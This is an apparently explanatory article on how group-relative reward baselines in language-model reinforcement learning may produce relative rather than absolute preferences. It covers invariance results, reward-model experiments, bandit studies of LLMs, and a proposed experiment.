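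Suppose an agent trains on the two pairs from the start of this reference, one with options worth 10 and 9 and the other with options worth 3 and 2, until it picks the better option in each pair 90 percent of the time. Its scores are then about +1.1 for the options worth 10 and 3, and −1.1 for those worth 9 and 2. When offered the options worth 9 and 3, it picks the one worth 3 in 90 percent of cases.

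The same agent reproduces all three of Klein and colleagues' results. When two pairs have equal gaps, their better options end up with equal scores. In the third experiment, the agent practices both pairs equally and learns in small steps along the average update. When it picks 0.8 over 0.7 in 72 percent of trials, it already picks 0.6 over 0.1 in 94 percent. At that point, the 0.6 option has a higher score than the 0.8 option, and the agent picks 0.6 in 71 percent of choices between the two.

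The agent ends up with relative preferences because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between their scores. The baseline does not cause this. The two scores in a pair are equal and opposite whether the program subtracts the group mean, a constant or nothing, and the average update is the same in each case.

### A constant for every prompt

Adding 100 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. More generally, the best policy stays the same if the amount added, c(x), depends only on the prompt x. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so the expected reward of every policy changes by the same amount, the average of c(x).

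A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't change this. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Adding c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all of these factors by e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If a model starts at 50 percent for each option and β is 1, training leads it to choose a reward of 10 over 9 in 73 percent of cases, and 3 over 2 equally often. The percentages would be the same if the rewards in the second pair were 103 and 102.

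*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. It shows that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses this result when training on several objectives at once. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal policy for a model that aims for the best of k attempts, and adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change that policy either.

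According to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), an optimal agent's behaviour reveals only the differences between its scores within a situation, so different rewards can produce the same policy. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the 73 percent figures whether the second pair was poor or excellent.

The argument holds only if the model's actions don't affect which prompts it gets. If an agent works through many steps and can steer towards one situation instead of another, it gets rewards that compare the two situations.

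### Two leagues that never meet

A relative-advantage baseline compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Training on separate prompts therefore ranks the responses within each prompt, but leaves open whether the lowest-ranked response to one prompt is better than the highest-ranked response to another. Expecting the highest-ranked response to be better because of its rank adds an assumption that isn't in the training results.

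The agent with one score per option has that assumption built in, but a language model may not, because it has no table of scores and the probability of an answer depends on the whole prompt. It could carry over a habit of favouring whatever won before, like that agent, or fall back on what it favoured before training. It could also infer which option should be better from what the options have in common. Ordinary training data help with this, because the same qualities recur on many prompts. If answers with a correct proof beat answers without one on thousands of questions, training gives the model good grounds to prefer a proof on a new question. In the football comparison, these recurring qualities correspond to teams that play in both leagues.

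Training programs do calculate the level that would answer this question. *Le Critique* (2026) describes group-relative methods as estimating a prompt's difficulty from several responses to it. The program subtracts that estimate from each response's reward and does not use it again.

An experiment in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) comes closest to measuring the harm this does. The researchers trained small reward models, which are graders that imitate human ratings, on groups of four rated answers to the same prompt. Some models learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers, and others learned only the differences. The researchers then used each model to pick the top 30 percent of answers from many prompts at once.

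At the larger size, the models that learned only differences were slightly better at ranking two answers to the same prompt, at 76.1 percent compared with 75.3. But the answers they picked across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate test, the researchers subtracted each prompt's typical score from the scores of six existing reward models. This couldn't change the rankings within prompts, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Each model's selection was still better than a random one. Because reward models score answers instead of producing them, these results are only indirect evidence about policies.

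### Language models at the slot machines

The human experiment has been easy to adapt for language models, at least as a test of how they use information in a prompt. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) described eight slot machines in four pairs, paying about $15 or $18, $21 or $24, $27 or $30, and $33 or $36. The prompt listed the results of all earlier rounds. After 20 rounds, the model had to choose between machines from different pairs.

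GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer the better machine from one pair to the worse machine from another, even though the second machine paid $3 more. The bias grew when the prompt stated how much more one machine had paid than the other. In that condition, Llama-2-70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing.

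The same researchers followed this up in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), which covered five tasks, four models and 1,200 runs. The table gives the average share of choices for the better-paying option.

| | Plain list of results | With comparisons spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| New pairs | 77.1% | 73.4% |

Comparisons helped with the original pairs and hurt with the new ones, which is the same trade-off that Bavard and colleagues found in people.

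These models are old, and current ones usually reason before they answer, which probably reduces the bias. The experiments also provide little evidence about training by reinforcement, because the models' weights never changed and the prompt contained every payoff. Hayes and colleagues also found the bias in Gemma-7B, which had only learned to predict text, so relative advantages can't have caused it there. With comparisons spelled out, Gemma-7B chose the option that had done better in its old pair 91 percent of the time, while a perfect chooser would have done so 62.5 percent of the time.

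Later work has mostly studied other aspects of how language models choose. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices from experience resemble people's but come from a strong tendency to follow the latest results. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had models choose repeatedly between two options. When the options were equally good, the models' slight preference for one position became a persistent habit, and when one was better, they rarely rechecked the other.

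Two other studies suggest that there may be no fixed value to carry over. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing sums of money. Plotted against the size of the sum, the ratings formed a pronounced curve when a model saw each sum alone and nearly a straight line when it could compare sums, which suggests that the models construct a valuation when asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of 15 countries on six traits shifted substantially with the setting in which a developer had placed the model. Preferences can therefore change with context for reasons unrelated to a baseline.

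### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of whether a model trained with group-relative rewards carries relative preferences to new choices. Such a test would not be hard to design. A researcher could invent names for a set of options, present them only in fixed pairs, and reward the model for each choice. The prompt would never state a payoff, so the model would have to learn the payoffs through changes to its weights. After training, the model would choose between options from different pairs, with no further rewards.

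With the options worth 10 or 9 and 3 or 2, the critical choice is between 9 and 3:

| What the model has learned | Choice between 9 and 3 |
|---|---|
| What each option pays | 9 |
| Only which option to pick in each pair | Whatever it would have chosen before training |
| A score for each option that carries over | 3 |

The model should answer "first" or "second", with the order randomized, because otherwise it could learn to say certain names. The names attached to the payoffs should differ between copies of the model. Every copy should take the final test both before and after training, since Gemma's results show that a bias can exist before training.

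To test whether the baseline matters, the researcher would train some copies with no baseline, some with the group mean as the baseline, and some with the group mean and division by the spread. The first two methods give the same average update, apart from a constant factor, so they should give similar results if training is long enough and the noise is small. If copies trained by both methods choose 3, the cause is learning in separate pairs, and removing the baseline would not help.

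Dividing by the spread should matter when the gaps are unequal. Suppose the options in one pair are worth 6 and 1, and those in another are worth 8 and 7. Without the division, an agent with one score per option learns the first pair faster and comes to prefer the 6 to the 8, as Klein and colleagues' participants did with the equivalent probabilities. With the division, it learns both pairs at the same speed and should be indifferent between the 6 and the 8. The division would therefore weaken this kind of reversal, though the agent would still choose 3 over 9.

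Another group of copies should occasionally see options from different pairs together during training. In the study by Juechems and colleagues, participants learned more accurate values when they merely expected such choices. If a few mixed prompts are enough to make the model choose 9, developers could prevent the problem with little effort.
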